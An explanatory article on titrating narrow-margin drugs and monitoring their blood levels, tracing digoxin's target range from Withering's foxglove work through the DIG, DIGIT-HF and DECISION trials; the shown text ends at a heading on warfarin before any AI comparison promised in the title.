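# Dose titration and blood-level monitoring for drugs with a narrow safety margin, and whether AI can be scaled up the same way

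## How doses are raised and blood levels are read

Dose titration means raising or lowering a medicine's dose in steps, using the patient's response to each step to decide the next. Doctors rely on it for narrow-margin drugs, whose harmful dose or blood level is only slightly above the effective one. Regulators describe these drugs as having a "narrow therapeutic index". Examples are digoxin (for heart failure and irregular heartbeat), warfarin (against blood clots), lithium (for bipolar disorder) and phenytoin (for epilepsy). For many narrow-margin drugs, doctors also use therapeutic drug monitoring, which means measuring the amount of drug in the blood to adjust the dose.

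Most medicines don't need titration or blood-level monitoring, because a standard dose suits nearly everyone well enough. When it doesn't, doctors can sometimes correct the dose in advance. In *The art and science of drug titration*, Caffrey and Borrelli (2020) give the example of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which a patient on dialysis gets intravenously every 24 hours instead of every 12 because failing kidneys clear it slowly. They call this a dose adjustment and reserve "titration" for dosing that follows a reading, a symptom or a set schedule of steps. Titration can mean raising a dose, lowering it, or lowering one drug while raising the drug that replaces it.

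### The margin between effect and harm

A dose-response curve plots how much of a drug people take against how much effect follows. For a wanted effect, the curve usually looks like a stretched S. Small doses do little, then the effect climbs until it levels off and a higher dose adds no benefit. Harm has a separate curve, further to the right. Habet (2021), in *Narrow Therapeutic Index drugs*, treats a drug's safety as depending on how steep the two curves are and how far apart. If they are steep and close together, a modest increase can move a patient from a dose that mostly helps to one that often injures. The curves may overlap for cancer chemotherapy and anaesthetic gases, which are given only by trained staff in specialised settings. Habet also acknowledges that the textbook pair of curves is somewhat idealised, since drug developers rarely test enough doses to draw either one properly.

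The therapeutic index is the ratio of a drug's highest tolerated dose to its lowest effective dose. According to *Precision Dosing Priority Criteria* (Tyson, Park and colleagues, 2020), doctors can give a drug with an index above 10 to most patients without much trouble. Some researchers put the cut-off for a "narrow" index at 2, and others put it at 3.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, has had its own test since the 1970s. Under FDA's *Criteria and evidence to assess actual or potential bioequivalence problems*, a drug counts as having a narrow safety margin if, for example, its minimum toxic concentration in the blood is less than twice its minimum effective concentration, and if using it safely requires careful titration and monitoring. The rule is meant only to help the agency spot competing versions of a drug that may not behave alike in the body.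 Habet finds it of little use to doctors, partly because companies do not routinely establish those two minimum concentrations.

A fuller description appears in FDA's *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, where Mehul Mehta, a division director at the agency, lists five general characteristics:

- there is little separation between effective and toxic doses, or between the matching blood levels;
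- a level that is too low or too high may lead to serious failure of the treatment or serious side effects;
- doctors monitor patients by laboratory measurements;
- the same person taking the same dose gets much the same exposure each time (low within-subject variability);
- doctors often change the dose by very small amounts.

In *Understanding Generic Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, Wenlei Jiang, an FDA adviser on generic drugs, defines low variability as no more than 30 per cent and a small change of dose as less than 20 per cent. Her slides also show how the agency has classified particular drugs.

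| Drug | Main use | Estimated toxic/effective ratio | Variability within one patient | Narrow-margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacrolimus | Preventing transplant rejection | about 2 | 21.9% | Yes |
| Carbamazepine | Epilepsy | 2.5 | 12.6% | Yes |
| Valproic acid | Epilepsy | 2 to 2.7 | 12.0% | Yes |
| Phenytoin | Epilepsy | 2.7 | 10.6% | Yes |
| Lamotrigine | Epilepsy | 10 | 10% | No |

The FDA classes carbamazepine and phenytoin as drugs with a narrow safety margin even though both have ratios above two, so the twofold figure is more an illustration than a cutoff.

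Low variability within one patient is on the list of dangers because adjusting doses from blood readings depends on it. Suppose a drug has a target range (the span of blood levels within which doctors expect it to help more than it harms) of 10 to 20 milligrams per litre, and a patient's level averages 15. If the level drifts by 10 per cent from week to week, readings fall between 13.5 and 16.5, and the doctor rightly leaves the dose alone. If it drifts by 40 per cent, readings run from 9 to 21 on the same dose. A doctor who measures 9 and raises the dose by two-thirds to reach 15 moves the patient's average to 25, well above the range, even though the measurement and the arithmetic were correct.

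Habet notes that differences between patients are relatively large for narrow-margin drugs. Clinicians measure blood levels because one person's ideal dose may be useless or toxic in somebody else.

### Half-life and steady state

A dose change takes time to show up fully in the blood, and how long depends on the drug's half-life, the time it takes for the amount in the body to fall by half. The body removes most drugs at a rate proportional to the amount present (StatPearls, *Elimination Half-Life of Drugs*, 2025). If k is the constant of proportionality, the amount falls from A₀ to A in time t, where ln(A₀/A) = kt. Setting A to half of A₀ gives a half-life of about 0.693/k.

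Now suppose that the patient takes the same dose day after day. At first more drug goes in than comes out, and the level climbs. Removal speeds up as it climbs, until intake and elimination balance. This balance is the steady state. The distance still to go halves with every half-life, just as the level itself would halve if the patient stopped taking the drug, which leads to a short formula:

fraction of steady state reached = 1 − 2^(−t/half-life)

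After one half-life the level reaches 50 per cent of its final value, after two 75 per cent, after three 87.5 per cent and after five about 97 per cent. Doctors usually treat four or five half-lives as long enough for the level to settle.

The formula does not include the size of the dose. Pharmacology2000's *Pharmacokinetics*, a teaching text, explains that doubling the rate at which a drug is given therefore doubles the final level but does not change how long it takes to reach that level.

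*Upholding or Breaking the Law of Superposition in Pharmacokinetics* illustrates the build-up with a made-up drug, "Canadamycin". Each 100 mg injection adds 20 mg per litre to the blood, and a quarter of that remains eight hours later. With an injection every eight hours, the peak is 20 mg per litre after the first, 25 after the second and 26.25 after the third, and it eventually levels off just under 26.7. The peak after the third injection is almost a third higher than after the first, although the doses are the same size.

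Raising a dose too early goes wrong in a way that can look like success. Return to the imaginary drug with the target range of 10 to 20, and give it a half-life of two days. The doctor starts with a daily dose that would eventually settle at 12, which is fine. On day 2 a blood test comes back at 6. The doctor takes this for a dose that is too small and doubles it. (The figures ignore the small rise and fall between one tablet and the next.)

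| Day | Level if the dose stays the same (mg/L) | Level if the doctor doubles it on day 2 (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 11.3 | 21.8 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 22.9 |

On day 4, the level on the doubled dose is 15, the middle of the range, so a doctor who stopped testing then would think the increase had worked. By day 8, the level is above the range and still rising toward 24. The original dose would have brought it into the range if given more time.

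Waiting for a drug to level off can harm someone who is seriously ill. Digoxin's half-life is about 36 hours, so the five half-lives it needs to level off take seven and a half days. Doctors can skip most of the wait with a loading dose, a large first dose that brings the drug to the intended level at once. *Pharmacokinetics in children with chronic kidney disease* gives the size of this dose as the target concentration multiplied by the drug's volume of distribution, the volume of fluid through which the drug appears to spread. The drawback is that doctors can't first see how the patient responds to a smaller amount.

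The formula depends on assumptions that often don't hold for sick people. According to StatPearls, these include healthy kidneys and liver and no interacting drugs. Carbamazepine gradually makes the liver break it down faster, so a dose that was right in the first weeks can become too small. With a few drugs, including phenytoin, the blood level doesn't rise in proportion to the dose, as it does with most drugs.

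### The feedback loop

Titration with blood tests is a cycle. The doctor picks a first dose based on the drug's label and patient factors such as weight and kidney function, then waits for the drug to reach steady state before having blood drawn. The timing of the draw matters because the level rises and falls between doses. Quest Diagnostics' *Drug Half-Life, Steady State, and Recommended Sample Collection Time* calls for a "trough" sample just before the next dose is due, or a "peak" sample two to three hours after a dose by mouth. The doctor compares the result with the target range and either keeps the dose or changes it and waits for steady state again. Adding a drug that speeds or slows the breakdown of the first one also means waiting again.

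*The Steps to Therapeutic Drug Monitoring* (Buclin, Thoma and colleagues, 2020) shows how to compare a blood level with its target, using the leukaemia drug imatinib. The example patient is a 35-year-old man who weighs 90 kg and takes 400 mg once a day. Nine hours after a tablet, his blood contains 845 micrograms per litre. The target is 1,000, and the accepted range is 750 to 1,500, but these figures apply to the trough, the level just before the next tablet. His next tablet is 15 hours away, and his level will keep falling until then. A statistical model combines the level expected in a man of his build with his measured level, weighting each by how uncertain it is. On that basis, 600 mg a day should bring his trough close to 1,000.

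Buclin and colleagues first ask whether a blood level is expected, and then whether it is suitable. A surprisingly low level can mean that the patient breaks the drug down unusually fast, that they missed tablets, or that the time of the last dose was recorded wrongly. Raising the dose makes sense in the first case. But if the patient had missed tablets and then takes the higher dose faithfully, they may end up with far too much of the drug in their blood.

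Unbound Medicine's *Pharmacokinetic Parameters* notes that a change in dose usually produces a similar change in blood level, so for many drugs the new dose can be calculated by simple proportion. If the level is 8 and the target is 10, the dose would need to rise by a quarter.

Blood-level monitoring does not suit every drug. Buclin and colleagues look for drugs whose levels differ a good deal between patients but stay fairly steady within each. The level should be consistently linked to the effect, the effect should reverse when the level changes, and treatment should last long enough to make monitoring worthwhile. There should also be no quick and convenient way to measure the drug's effect, because they would rather use such a measure where it exists. This last condition rules out some of the best-known narrow-margin drugs.

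In effect monitoring, doctors adjust a dose by measuring an effect of the drug instead of its blood level. Warfarin is the standard example. Patients with the same amount of it in their blood can respond very differently, so doctors measure how slowly the blood clots and largely ignore the concentration. In septic shock, doctors raise the dose of norepinephrine, a drug that tightens blood vessels, until mean arterial pressure reaches 65 mmHg. In epilepsy, doctors often have no comparable effect to measure. The drug is meant to prevent seizures, and a doctor may wait months to learn whether it is doing so. Blood levels and clotting times are both surrogate measures, used because they are quicker to obtain than counts of the outcomes patients care about, such as strokes or deaths.

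Effect monitoring is older than blood-level monitoring. Buclin and colleagues date modern effect monitoring to the 1920s, when doctors began treating diabetes with insulin and had to follow the sugar in patients' blood or urine closely. In the 1950s, a clotting test made it possible to give people warfarin. Blood-level monitoring followed in the 1960s for lithium, digoxin, phenytoin and a few other drugs, though according to *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Antidepressants* it was then done in research laboratories and reached ordinary clinics only in the 1970s. When it was introduced, there was little evidence from randomised trials that it helped patients.

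### "Start low, go slow"

The best-known rule of titration is for older patients. HealthTrust (2020), a purchasing organisation for US hospitals, teaches it in its course material on narrow-margin drugs, which recommends starting at lower doses, raising them slowly, monitoring closely, and expecting the drug to work at the lower end of the usual range. With age, the liver's enzymes work less well and the kidneys excrete less, so drugs have longer half-lives. Tyson and colleagues add that older patients are more sensitive to certain narrow-margin drugs, including those that thin the blood or depress the nervous system, so even a normal level can be too much.

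The imaginary drug shows what each half of the rule protects against. A second equation gives the half-life as 0.693 times the volume of distribution divided by clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of drug in a given time. Poor kidney function might halve the clearance, which would double both the half-life, from two days to four, and the final level. The starting dose that settled at 12 in a younger patient would then settle at 24 in an older one, above the range, and only a lower starting dose prevents that. The slower climb can also make a blood test misleading. On day 10, when the younger patient was practically at steady state, the older patient's level would be 19.8, which is inside the range but still rising because the full wait for steady state is now 20 days.

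Slow increases guard against other harms in patients of any age. Doctors start venetoclax, a leukaemia drug, at 20 mg a day and take five weeks to reach 400 mg, because killing too many cancer cells at once floods the body with their contents. They also raise lamotrigine gradually, even though its ratio in the FDA table is a comfortable 10, because a fast increase raises the risk of a rash that can become life-threatening.

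Tyson and colleagues object that step-by-step titration is inefficient and delays the benefit of treatment, which matters a great deal if the disease is dangerous. The right pace is also usually unknown. Caffrey and Borrelli report that schedules vary widely in practice because there is little evidence to choose between them.

### How target ranges were set

The whole cycle depends on the target range, and many ranges rest on weak evidence. The lower limit should mark where benefit begins, and the upper limit where harm becomes too frequent. But *Overview of systematic reviews of therapeutic ranges* (Cooney, Loke and colleagues, 2017) reports that many ranges came from expert opinion or from small studies of the 1960s and 1970s. It cites, for example, a 1960 study of phenytoin and a 1970 study of digoxin. Most drugs then kept a single range for all ages and diseases, even as doctors began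 giving them to new kinds of patients. Guidelines for carbamazepine set the lower limit anywhere from 4 to 8 milligrams per litre and the upper limit anywhere from 8 to 12, so a patient at 8 could be at the bottom of one range and the top of another.

Cooney and colleagues searched for every systematic review that had tested how blood levels relate to patients' outcomes, and found ten. These were published between 2006 and 2016 and covered drugs for transplants, bowel disease, infections, asthma and psychosis. None could give a definitive range. Three found that higher levels went with better results, but found no level at which benefit clearly began or harm clearly outweighed it. A review of thiopurines, which doctors use to treat inflammatory bowel disease, found that the accepted range predicted toxicity in children but not benefit.

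The reviews themselves were part of the problem. Only five of the ten looked at side effects, which are needed to set an upper limit. Some also reused a threshold from earlier work. The review of vancomycin, an antibiotic, compared patients above and below 15 milligrams per litre because a previous study had used that figure, but a comparison at a single threshold cannot show whether 12 or 18 would have been better. The most useful evidence would come from trials that randomly assign patients to different blood-level ranges of the same drug. Such trials are uncommon, although lithium has had one.

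The finding needs some care in use because none of the ten reviews covered digoxin, warfarin, lithium or phenytoin. Cooney and colleagues also point out that some drugs, such as the aminoglycoside antibiotics, have considerable evidence for their ranges that nobody has yet reviewed systematically. Still, the problem continued after the 1970s. In 2010, the FDA sent the maker of imatinib a warning letter for promoting blood tests to keep patients above a certain drug level, a strategy that lacked robust evidence.

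*Automated Interlaboratory Comparison of Therapeutic Drug Monitoring Data* describes an alternative for doctors who distrust the published range. The doctor titrates the dose until the treatment seems to be working as well as it can, then uses the patient's blood level at that point as the standard for later readings.

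## Digoxin and the lowering of its target blood level

Digoxin is one of the digitalis glycosides, heart drugs that come from foxglove plants. Doctors used foxglove for almost two centuries before they could reliably measure digoxin in the blood. Once they could measure it, they accepted levels up to 2.0 nanograms per millilitre (ng/ml; a nanogram is a billionth of a gram). The usual target in heart failure is now 0.5 to 0.9 ng/ml. Most of the evidence for the lower target comes from re-analyses of a trial that was not designed to compare blood levels.

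### Withering's signs for stopping

In *An Account of the Foxglove and some of its Medical Uses* (1785), the Birmingham physician William Withering described what he had learned from ten years of giving the plant to patients. Most had dropsy, a build-up of fluid often caused by heart failure. His interest began in 1775 with a family remedy that an old woman in Shropshire had long kept secret. It contained twenty or more herbs, and he concluded that foxglove was the one that worked.

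At first Withering gave far too much foxglove. Squill, another plant remedy for dropsy, tends to work best when it makes the patient queasy, so he assumed that foxglove had to do the same and kept giving it after the sickness started. He then noticed that the nausea, once begun, kept returning for days without further doses, and he told patients to stop when they first felt it. Later he saw that patients often began to pass a lot of urine, the intended effect, before they felt sick, and that sickness or diarrhoea could cut the flow short. So he told them to stop as soon as any of these effects appeared. This seemed safe for two or three years, until he met patients whose pulse slowed alarmingly with no other warning, and he made a slowing pulse another reason to stop.

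By 1785 Withering was giving adults one to three grains of powdered leaf twice a day (a grain is about 65 milligrams) and stopping at the first effect on the kidneys, stomach, pulse or bowels. The doses stayed the same size, but the drug built up in the body. He insisted on leaving enough time between doses, because a patient could swallow a harmful amount before the signs appeared.

Withering's patients could usually take about thirty grains of foxglove in all before nausea began. At four grains a day, which he thought enough for most people with dropsy, they would have reached that total in roughly a week. Chemists later found that the main active substance in purple foxglove is digitoxin, a close relative of digoxin with a half-life of about a week, so a fixed daily dose keeps building up for about five weeks. When the nausea began, the level would have been only about halfway to steady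 state.

Withering also had to make sure one dose was as strong as the next. The strength of fresh leaves varied with the season. One patient's first course, in December, used six drams of leaves to a pint of water, but his third, later that winter, needed four ounces, over five times as much. Withering eventually settled on picking the leaves when the plant was flowering, then drying them and grinding them to powder. He stopped boiling them because he suspected long boiling weakened them.

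Other doctors were less careful. Withering's friend Dr Stokes described a woman in the Edinburgh Infirmary whose urine began to flow on the second day of treatment and whose swelling began to go down on the third. Although this dose was working, her doctors then more than quadrupled the daily amount. By the fifth day she was sick and her pulse had fallen to 50. On the seventh, still treating nausea as something to aim for, they ordered a quadruple dose every three hours to bring it back. Her pulse sank to 35 and she died on the sixteenth day.

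### Poisoning that looks like heart disease

A rule to stop at the first sign of poisoning works only if the doctor can tell that the drug caused the sign. In February 1777, Withering prescribed foxglove for a 45-year-old woman with dropsy who was well enough to run her household. She died suddenly on the third day after his visit, without having taken any foxglove, because heavy snow had kept the apothecary from getting the leaves. Withering asked whether people would have blamed the drug if she had taken it.

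The effects of too much digoxin are hard to tell apart from the conditions it treats. People take it because their heart is failing or beating irregularly, and too much of it also makes the heart beat irregularly. Nausea and loss of appetite can come from the drug or from severe heart failure. When a patient's heartbeat worsens, the doctor may need to raise the dose or stop the drug at once.

The drug's benefit and its harm also come from the same action. Pumps in heart muscle cells constantly move sodium out and potassium in, and digoxin blocks some of them. *Digoxin Revisited* (Saad, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) explains that sodium then builds up inside the cell and hampers a second transporter, which normally uses the difference in sodium across the cell membrane to push calcium out. Calcium builds up as well, which makes the muscle contract harder, but too much calcium can set off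 extra beats. Digoxin also acts through the vagus nerve to slow electrical signals on their way to the heart's lower chambers. This helps a patient whose heart is racing, but too much digoxin can block the signals.

Nobody knew any of this in Withering's time. The Swiss physiologist Hans Schatzmann found in 1953 that digitalis drugs block the transport of sodium and potassium in red blood cells, and Jens Christian Skou in Denmark identified the pump responsible in 1957. To decide how much to give a particular patient, doctors still needed a measurement that did not depend on the state of the heart.

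### Measuring digoxin in the blood

Digoxin was hard to measure because a patient on an ordinary dose has only about a billionth of a gram (1 ng) in each millilitre of blood. In 1969 Thomas Smith, Vincent Butler and Edgar Haber published a practical method, a radioimmunoassay. It uses antibodies from rabbits immunised with digoxin attached to a protein. A technician adds a known amount of radioactive digoxin to the patient's sample, and the radioactive and ordinary digoxin compete for places on the antibodies. Charcoal then removes the digoxin that has not attached. The more digoxin the patient's sample contains, the less radioactivity remains on the antibodies, so the technician can find the level by comparing the result with those from samples of known strength. The test took an hour and could detect 0.2 ng/ml.

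In *Digoxin Intoxication* (1970), Smith and Haber compared the digoxin blood levels of patients at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston who were taking the drug without trouble with those of patients whose heart rhythm it had disturbed.

| | No toxicity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 131 | 48 |
| Average daily dose | 0.31 mg | 0.36 mg |
| Average blood level | 1.4 ng/ml | 3.7 ng/ml |
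| High blood urea, a sign of failing kidneys | 5% | 31% |
| Nausea, disturbed vision or similar symptoms | 3% | 38% |

The doses were about the same, but the poisoned patients had on average more than twice as much digoxin in their blood. Poorer kidney function was a large part of the reason, since the kidneys remove most of the drug. Most of the patients with a dangerous heart rhythm had no nausea or trouble with their vision (last row), so a doctor who followed Withering's method and waited for those symptoms would have missed these patients.

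Digoxin levels in patients with and without toxicity overlapped between 1.6 and 3.0 ng/ml. About 90 per cent of the patients without toxicity had levels of 2.0 or below, and 87 per cent of those with toxicity had levels above 2.0. Smith and Haber judged that toxicity was unlikely below 1.5 and very likely above 3.0 in patients with heart disease. They also warned that no single level could be used to decide whether to continue the drug.

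The chance that a patient with a high reading has toxicity depends on how common toxicity is. Earlier reports had put the rate at 7 to 20 per cent of hospital patients on these drugs. If 100 out of 1,000 patients had toxicity, the study's percentages imply that 87 of them would have levels above 2.0, but so would about 90 of the 900 without toxicity. Only about half of the patients with a high reading would therefore have toxicity.

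The study's results also depended on how it defined toxicity. Patients counted as toxic if they had one of several listed rhythm disturbances and it went away when they stopped the drug. Three of them had definite or probable heart attacks, which could have caused the same disturbances without any digoxin. Smith and Haber found another 48 patients whom they could not classify as toxic or nontoxic even in hindsight. Their average level was 1.9, within the overlap between the two groups, so the test was least decisive for the patients who were hardest to classify by other means.

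Peck, Sheiner and colleagues (1973), in *Computer-Assisted Digoxin Therapy*, tested whether a computer program might avoid the need for blood tests by calculating the right dose in advance from a patient's size and kidney function. They randomly divided 42 patients into two groups. Doctors chose a desired blood level for every patient, and in one group the program suggested the dose that should produce it. The program did slightly better than unaided doctors, but the errors were still "unacceptably large". Because so much of the difference between patients remained unexplained, Peck and colleagues argued that doctors should measure the level and correct the dose from the result. Their trial could not show that measuring made patients safer, because they measured levels repeatedly in both groups and saw no toxicity in either.

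In 1974 the Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program, which tracked drug reactions in hospital patients, reported less digoxin toxicity where doctors measured blood levels. But patients were not randomly assigned to testing, so the comparison shows only that less toxicity and more testing went together. Doctors who take up a new test early may also be more cautious with doses, or may see patients with healthier kidneys. Test results could also affect which cases were recorded as toxicity. A doctor who knows that a patient's level is 1.0 may attribute an abnormal heartbeat to the disease, while a doctor without the result would have recorded digoxin poisoning. A fairer comparison would measure every patient's level, choose at random which doctors saw the results, and have someone who had not seen them judge the toxicity.

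### The DIG trial and the lower range

These early studies were mainly about avoiding poisoning. They did not show whether patients with a level of 1.4 lived longer than those with a level of 0.7, or whether digoxin lengthened life at all.

The Digitalis Investigation Group (DIG) addressed the second of these questions in a trial published in 1997. The main part of the trial included 6,800 patients with heart failure and a regular heartbeat, who took either digoxin or a placebo on top of the standard drugs of the time. Saad and colleagues report that over about three years 34.8 per cent of the digoxin group died, compared with 35.1 per cent of the placebo group. But fewer patients on digoxin went into hospital with worsening heart failure, 26.8 per cent compared with 34.7 per cent on placebo.

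The investigators set doses by a published formula and accepted levels between 0.5 and 2.0 ng/ml. Several teams later suspected that digoxin might have helped patients with low levels and harmed those with high ones, a difference that would not be visible in the overall result. In 2003 Rathore and colleagues reanalysed the trial's data on men, grouping those on digoxin by their blood level one month after the start. A summary for family doctors, *Optimal digoxin range for men is 0.5 to 0.8 ng/mL* (2003), gives a death rate of 29.9 per cent for men with levels in that range and 36.2 per cent for men on placebo. At 1.2 ng/ml and above, the death rate was 11.8 percentage points higher than on placebo.

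Other teams did the same for other groups of patients. Adams, Patterson and colleagues studied women in *Relationship of serum digoxin concentration to mortality and morbidity in women* (2005). In *Digoxin and reduction in mortality and hospitalization in heart failure* (2006), Ahmed and colleagues also included patients whose hearts still pumped fairly normally, from a smaller companion trial. A later analysis, *Dose response characterization of the association of serum digoxin concentration with mortality* (2016), treated the level as a continuous scale. All three report hazard ratios, which compare the death rate on digoxin with the rate on placebo. A ratio of 0.77 means the death rate was 23 per cent lower on digoxin.

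| Re-analysis | Patients | Blood level (ng/ml) | Deaths compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Men | 0.5–0.8 | 6.3 points lower |
| 2003 | Men | 1.2 and above | 11.8 points higher |
| 2005 | Women | 0.5–0.9 | Ratio 0.8, compatible with no effect |
| 2005 | Women | 1.2–2.0 | Ratio 1.33 |
| 2006 | All | 0.5–0.9 | Ratio 0.77 |
| 2006 | All | 1.0 and above | No effect |
| 2016 | Weakened pumping | 0.5–0.7 | Ratio 0.77 |
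| 2016 | Weakened pumping | 1.6–2.0 | Ratio 1.33 |

All four analyses use the same trial and largely the same blood samples, so their apparent consistency is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. At high levels, the 2006 analysis found no effect on deaths, while the others found harm. One likely reason is that its top group started at 1.0, which included patients whose levels were only slightly above the new range.

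According to Saad and colleagues, the findings lowered the usual target from 0.5–2.0 to 0.5–0.9. Many doctors would now reduce the dose at a level of 1.4, which was the average among patients without toxicity in Boston in 1970.

### Why a high level may be only a marker

The DIG investigators randomly assigned who would take digoxin, but not the blood level each patient reached, which depended partly on the patient's kidneys. Weak kidneys clear digoxin slowly, which raises the level, and people with heart failure and weak kidneys are more likely to die whatever drugs they take. High levels could therefore be associated with more deaths even if they did no harm.

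Differences in kidney function could make low blood levels of digoxin look safer even if the drug had no effect on survival. Suppose it has none, and that a thousand patients take it, half with healthy kidneys and half with poor ones. Of those with healthy kidneys, 30 per cent die and 80 per cent have low blood levels. Of those with poor kidneys, 40 per cent die and 30 per cent have low levels.

| Blood level | Healthy kidneys | Poor kidneys | Total | Deaths |
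|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 150 | 550 | 180 (33%) |
| High | 100 | 350 | 450 | 170 (38%) |

In a placebo group with the same mix of kidney function, 35 per cent would die. So this ineffective drug would seem to save lives at low blood levels, kill at high ones and make no difference overall, much as digoxin did in the DIG trial.

Other drugs, as well as the kidneys, can affect digoxin levels. In *Interpreting the DIGIT-HF trial*, Leiva-Murillo, Ventosa-Blázquez and Solé-González (2026) identify several common heart drugs that can do this, including amiodarone and verapamil. Doctors give amiodarone for serious rhythm disturbances, so a patient who takes it may have both a higher digoxin level and a more dangerous heart condition.

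The re-analyses adjusted statistically for recorded differences between patients, and the differences among the men in DIG are larger than those in the invented example. High levels may well cause harm, but adjustment is only as good as the measurements behind it. Smith and Haber had already noted that blood urea, their measure of kidney function, was an inadequate guide to how well the kidneys filter. The DIG analyses also used one blood sample from the first weeks to represent a patient's exposure over about three years, during which the kidneys could get worse.

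Doctors still had good reason to lower the target before anyone established whether high levels were harmful. In the 2006 analysis, patients with levels of 0.5 to 0.9 had at least as large a reduction in hospital admissions for heart failure as patients with higher levels. A smaller dose avoids any harm that high levels may cause, and patients seem to lose little by taking less.

### Two new trials with lower doses

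By the 2020s, doctors had several newer drugs for heart failure. American guidelines, which had strongly recommended digoxin in 2005, recommended it only weakly in 2022. Two trials then tested whether digitalis still helped.

DIGIT-HF (2025) used digitoxin, the substance that Withering had unknowingly been giving. The liver can break it down, so its level depends less on the kidneys than digoxin's does. Patients started on 0.07 mg a day, and doctors measured the blood level once, after six weeks, when it should have levelled off (Leiva-Murillo and colleagues). They then adjusted the dose to keep the level between 8 and 18 ng/ml. This range is much higher than digoxin's because more of the digitoxin in the blood is attached to proteins. After the test, 58 per cent of patients stayed on the same dose and 34 per cent had to take less.

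Over three years, 39.5 per cent of the 613 patients on digitoxin died or went into hospital with worsening heart failure, compared with 44.1 per cent of the 599 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.82, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.69 to 0.98. On these figures, doctors would have to treat 22 people to prevent one death or first admission. The reductions in deaths alone and in admissions alone could each have been due to chance. Serious adverse events were more common on digitoxin, at 4.7 per cent against 2.8 per cent on placebo.

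The trial recruited only 1,240 of the planned 2,190 patients, and more than half of each group stopped the tablets for reasons other than death. Leiva-Murillo and colleagues count the single blood test as a strength because it is much simpler than the usual monitoring of digoxin. The American College of Cardiology's *Adding Another Digit to Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy For Heart Failure?* (2025) is more doubtful that ordinary clinics could match the trial's monitoring, and cautions against applying the trial's results to digoxin.

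DECISION (2026) tested digoxin with a target blood level of 0.5 to 0.9 ng/ml. Its design paper, *Efficacy and safety of low-dose digoxin in patients with heart failure*, cites the suspicion that the DIG dose had been too high as one reason for the trial. Doctors at 43 Dutch centres gave 1,001 patients either placebo or digoxin, usually 0.0625 to 0.125 mg a day. The main outcome was the total number of deaths from heart and circulatory disease and of hospital admissions and urgent visits for worsening heart failure. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports 238 such events in the digoxin group and 291 in the placebo group.

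This gave a rate ratio of 0.81, almost the same as in DIGIT-HF, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 1.07. The data fit anything from a 39 per cent reduction to a 7 per cent increase, so DECISION missed its main goal. Saad and colleagues think the trial was probably too small, because its patients were less seriously ill and had fewer events to prevent. UMCG, the Groningen hospital that led the research, announced in *Digoxin heart failure researchers* that its three studies had shown digoxin to be a valuable fifth drug for heart failure, but DECISION alone doesn't support that conclusion.

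One of the other two studies, *Efficacy and Safety of Digitalis Glycosides in Heart Failure* (Damman, van Veldhuisen and Bauersachs, 2026), pooled the three placebo-controlled trials that each had more than 1,000 patients: DIG, DIGIT-HF and DECISION. Among 9,013 patients, digitalis reduced the combined risk of death from heart and circulatory disease or a first episode of worsening heart failure by 15 per cent (interval 10 to 20). Nearly all of the benefit came from fewer episodes of worsening. Deaths hardly changed (hazard ratio 0.97 for death from any cause).

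The pooled result is good evidence that digitalis keeps some people with heart failure out of hospital. It is much weaker evidence for the low target, because about three-quarters of the patients came from DIG, where doctors accepted levels up to 2.0. DECISION might have shown a survival benefit if low levels saved as many lives as the re-analyses suggested, but its hazard ratio for death from heart and circulatory disease was 0.93, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.26, which is too wide to confirm such a benefit or rule it out.

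Neither of the new trials compared a low target with a high one, or monitored dosing with unmonitored dosing. Each trial set one target for everyone on the active drug and compared the drug with placebo. In DIGIT-HF, a third of the patients on digitoxin took less after their blood test, so the test changed what doctors did. To find out whether that helped, the investigators would have needed another group that stayed on 0.07 mg without a test.

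Dig-RHD, a separate trial in India described by Saad and colleagues, suggests that the answer may depend on the patients. It included 1,769 people with rheumatic heart disease, in which damage from an earlier infection scars the heart valves. Doctors chose the dose from age, weight and kidney function, most often 0.25 mg on five days a week. In the digoxin group, 31.4 per cent died or developed new or worsening heart failure, against 35.5 per cent on placebo. The patients were 46 on average, compared with 73 in DECISION, and the trial excluded anyone with kidney insufficiency. Digoxin could easily build up too far in the older group at a dose that needs little checking in the younger one.

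### When patients stopped taking digoxin

Stopping the drug has been the safeguard in digitalis treatment since Withering. It was also how Smith and Haber confirmed that a patient had been poisoned. Stopping digoxin can look like the cautious choice when a doctor is unsure whether it is still useful.

The DECISION investigators tested this at the end of their trial. *Blinded withdrawal of randomized treatment with low-dose digoxin or placebo* (van der Meer, van Veldhuisen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 587 patients who were still taking their tablets, 288 on digoxin and 299 on placebo. All of them stopped, and for the next six weeks neither they nor their doctors knew which tablets they had been taking. The digoxin group had 14 events (12 hospital admissions for heart failure and two urgent visits), and the placebo group had two (one admission and one death).

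The 14 events happened to only ten people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The rate ratio was 7.37, with a confidence interval from 1.56 to 34.88. The investigators had planned the six-week visits in advance but had not written a formal plan for the statistical analysis. The patients were also a selected group, healthier on average than those who had died or dropped out. Other measurements support the finding, though. After patients stopped digoxin, their average heart rate rose by almost four beats a minute, and a blood marker of strain on the heart rose by 14 per cent. In the placebo group, heart rate rose by only one beat a minute and the marker did not change.

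If patients had only lost the drug's benefit, they should have ended up like the placebo group. Their heart rate and strain marker moved towards the placebo group's values without passing them, but their event rate rose far above the placebo group's. In the 100 days before stopping, the two groups had similar rates, 5.7 and 6.5 events per 100 patients per year. Afterwards the rate was 42.8 in those who had stopped digoxin and 5.9 in those who had stopped placebo. Chance may have inflated the difference. It is also possible that the heart and circulation adapt to digoxin over the years and cope badly without it, which would make stopping harmful in its own right.

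These patients had no sign of poisoning and their median level was 0.6 ng/ml, so the result is no reason to keep giving digoxin to someone who has too much of it. But it does mean that a doctor who stops a well-tolerated dose should watch the patient as closely as after an increase. The patients in DECISION stopped the drug abruptly, and it would have been almost gone within eight days. No group reduced the dose in steps, so nobody knows whether a slower withdrawal would have kept some of those ten people out of hospital.

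## Warfarin and dosing by a delayed effect

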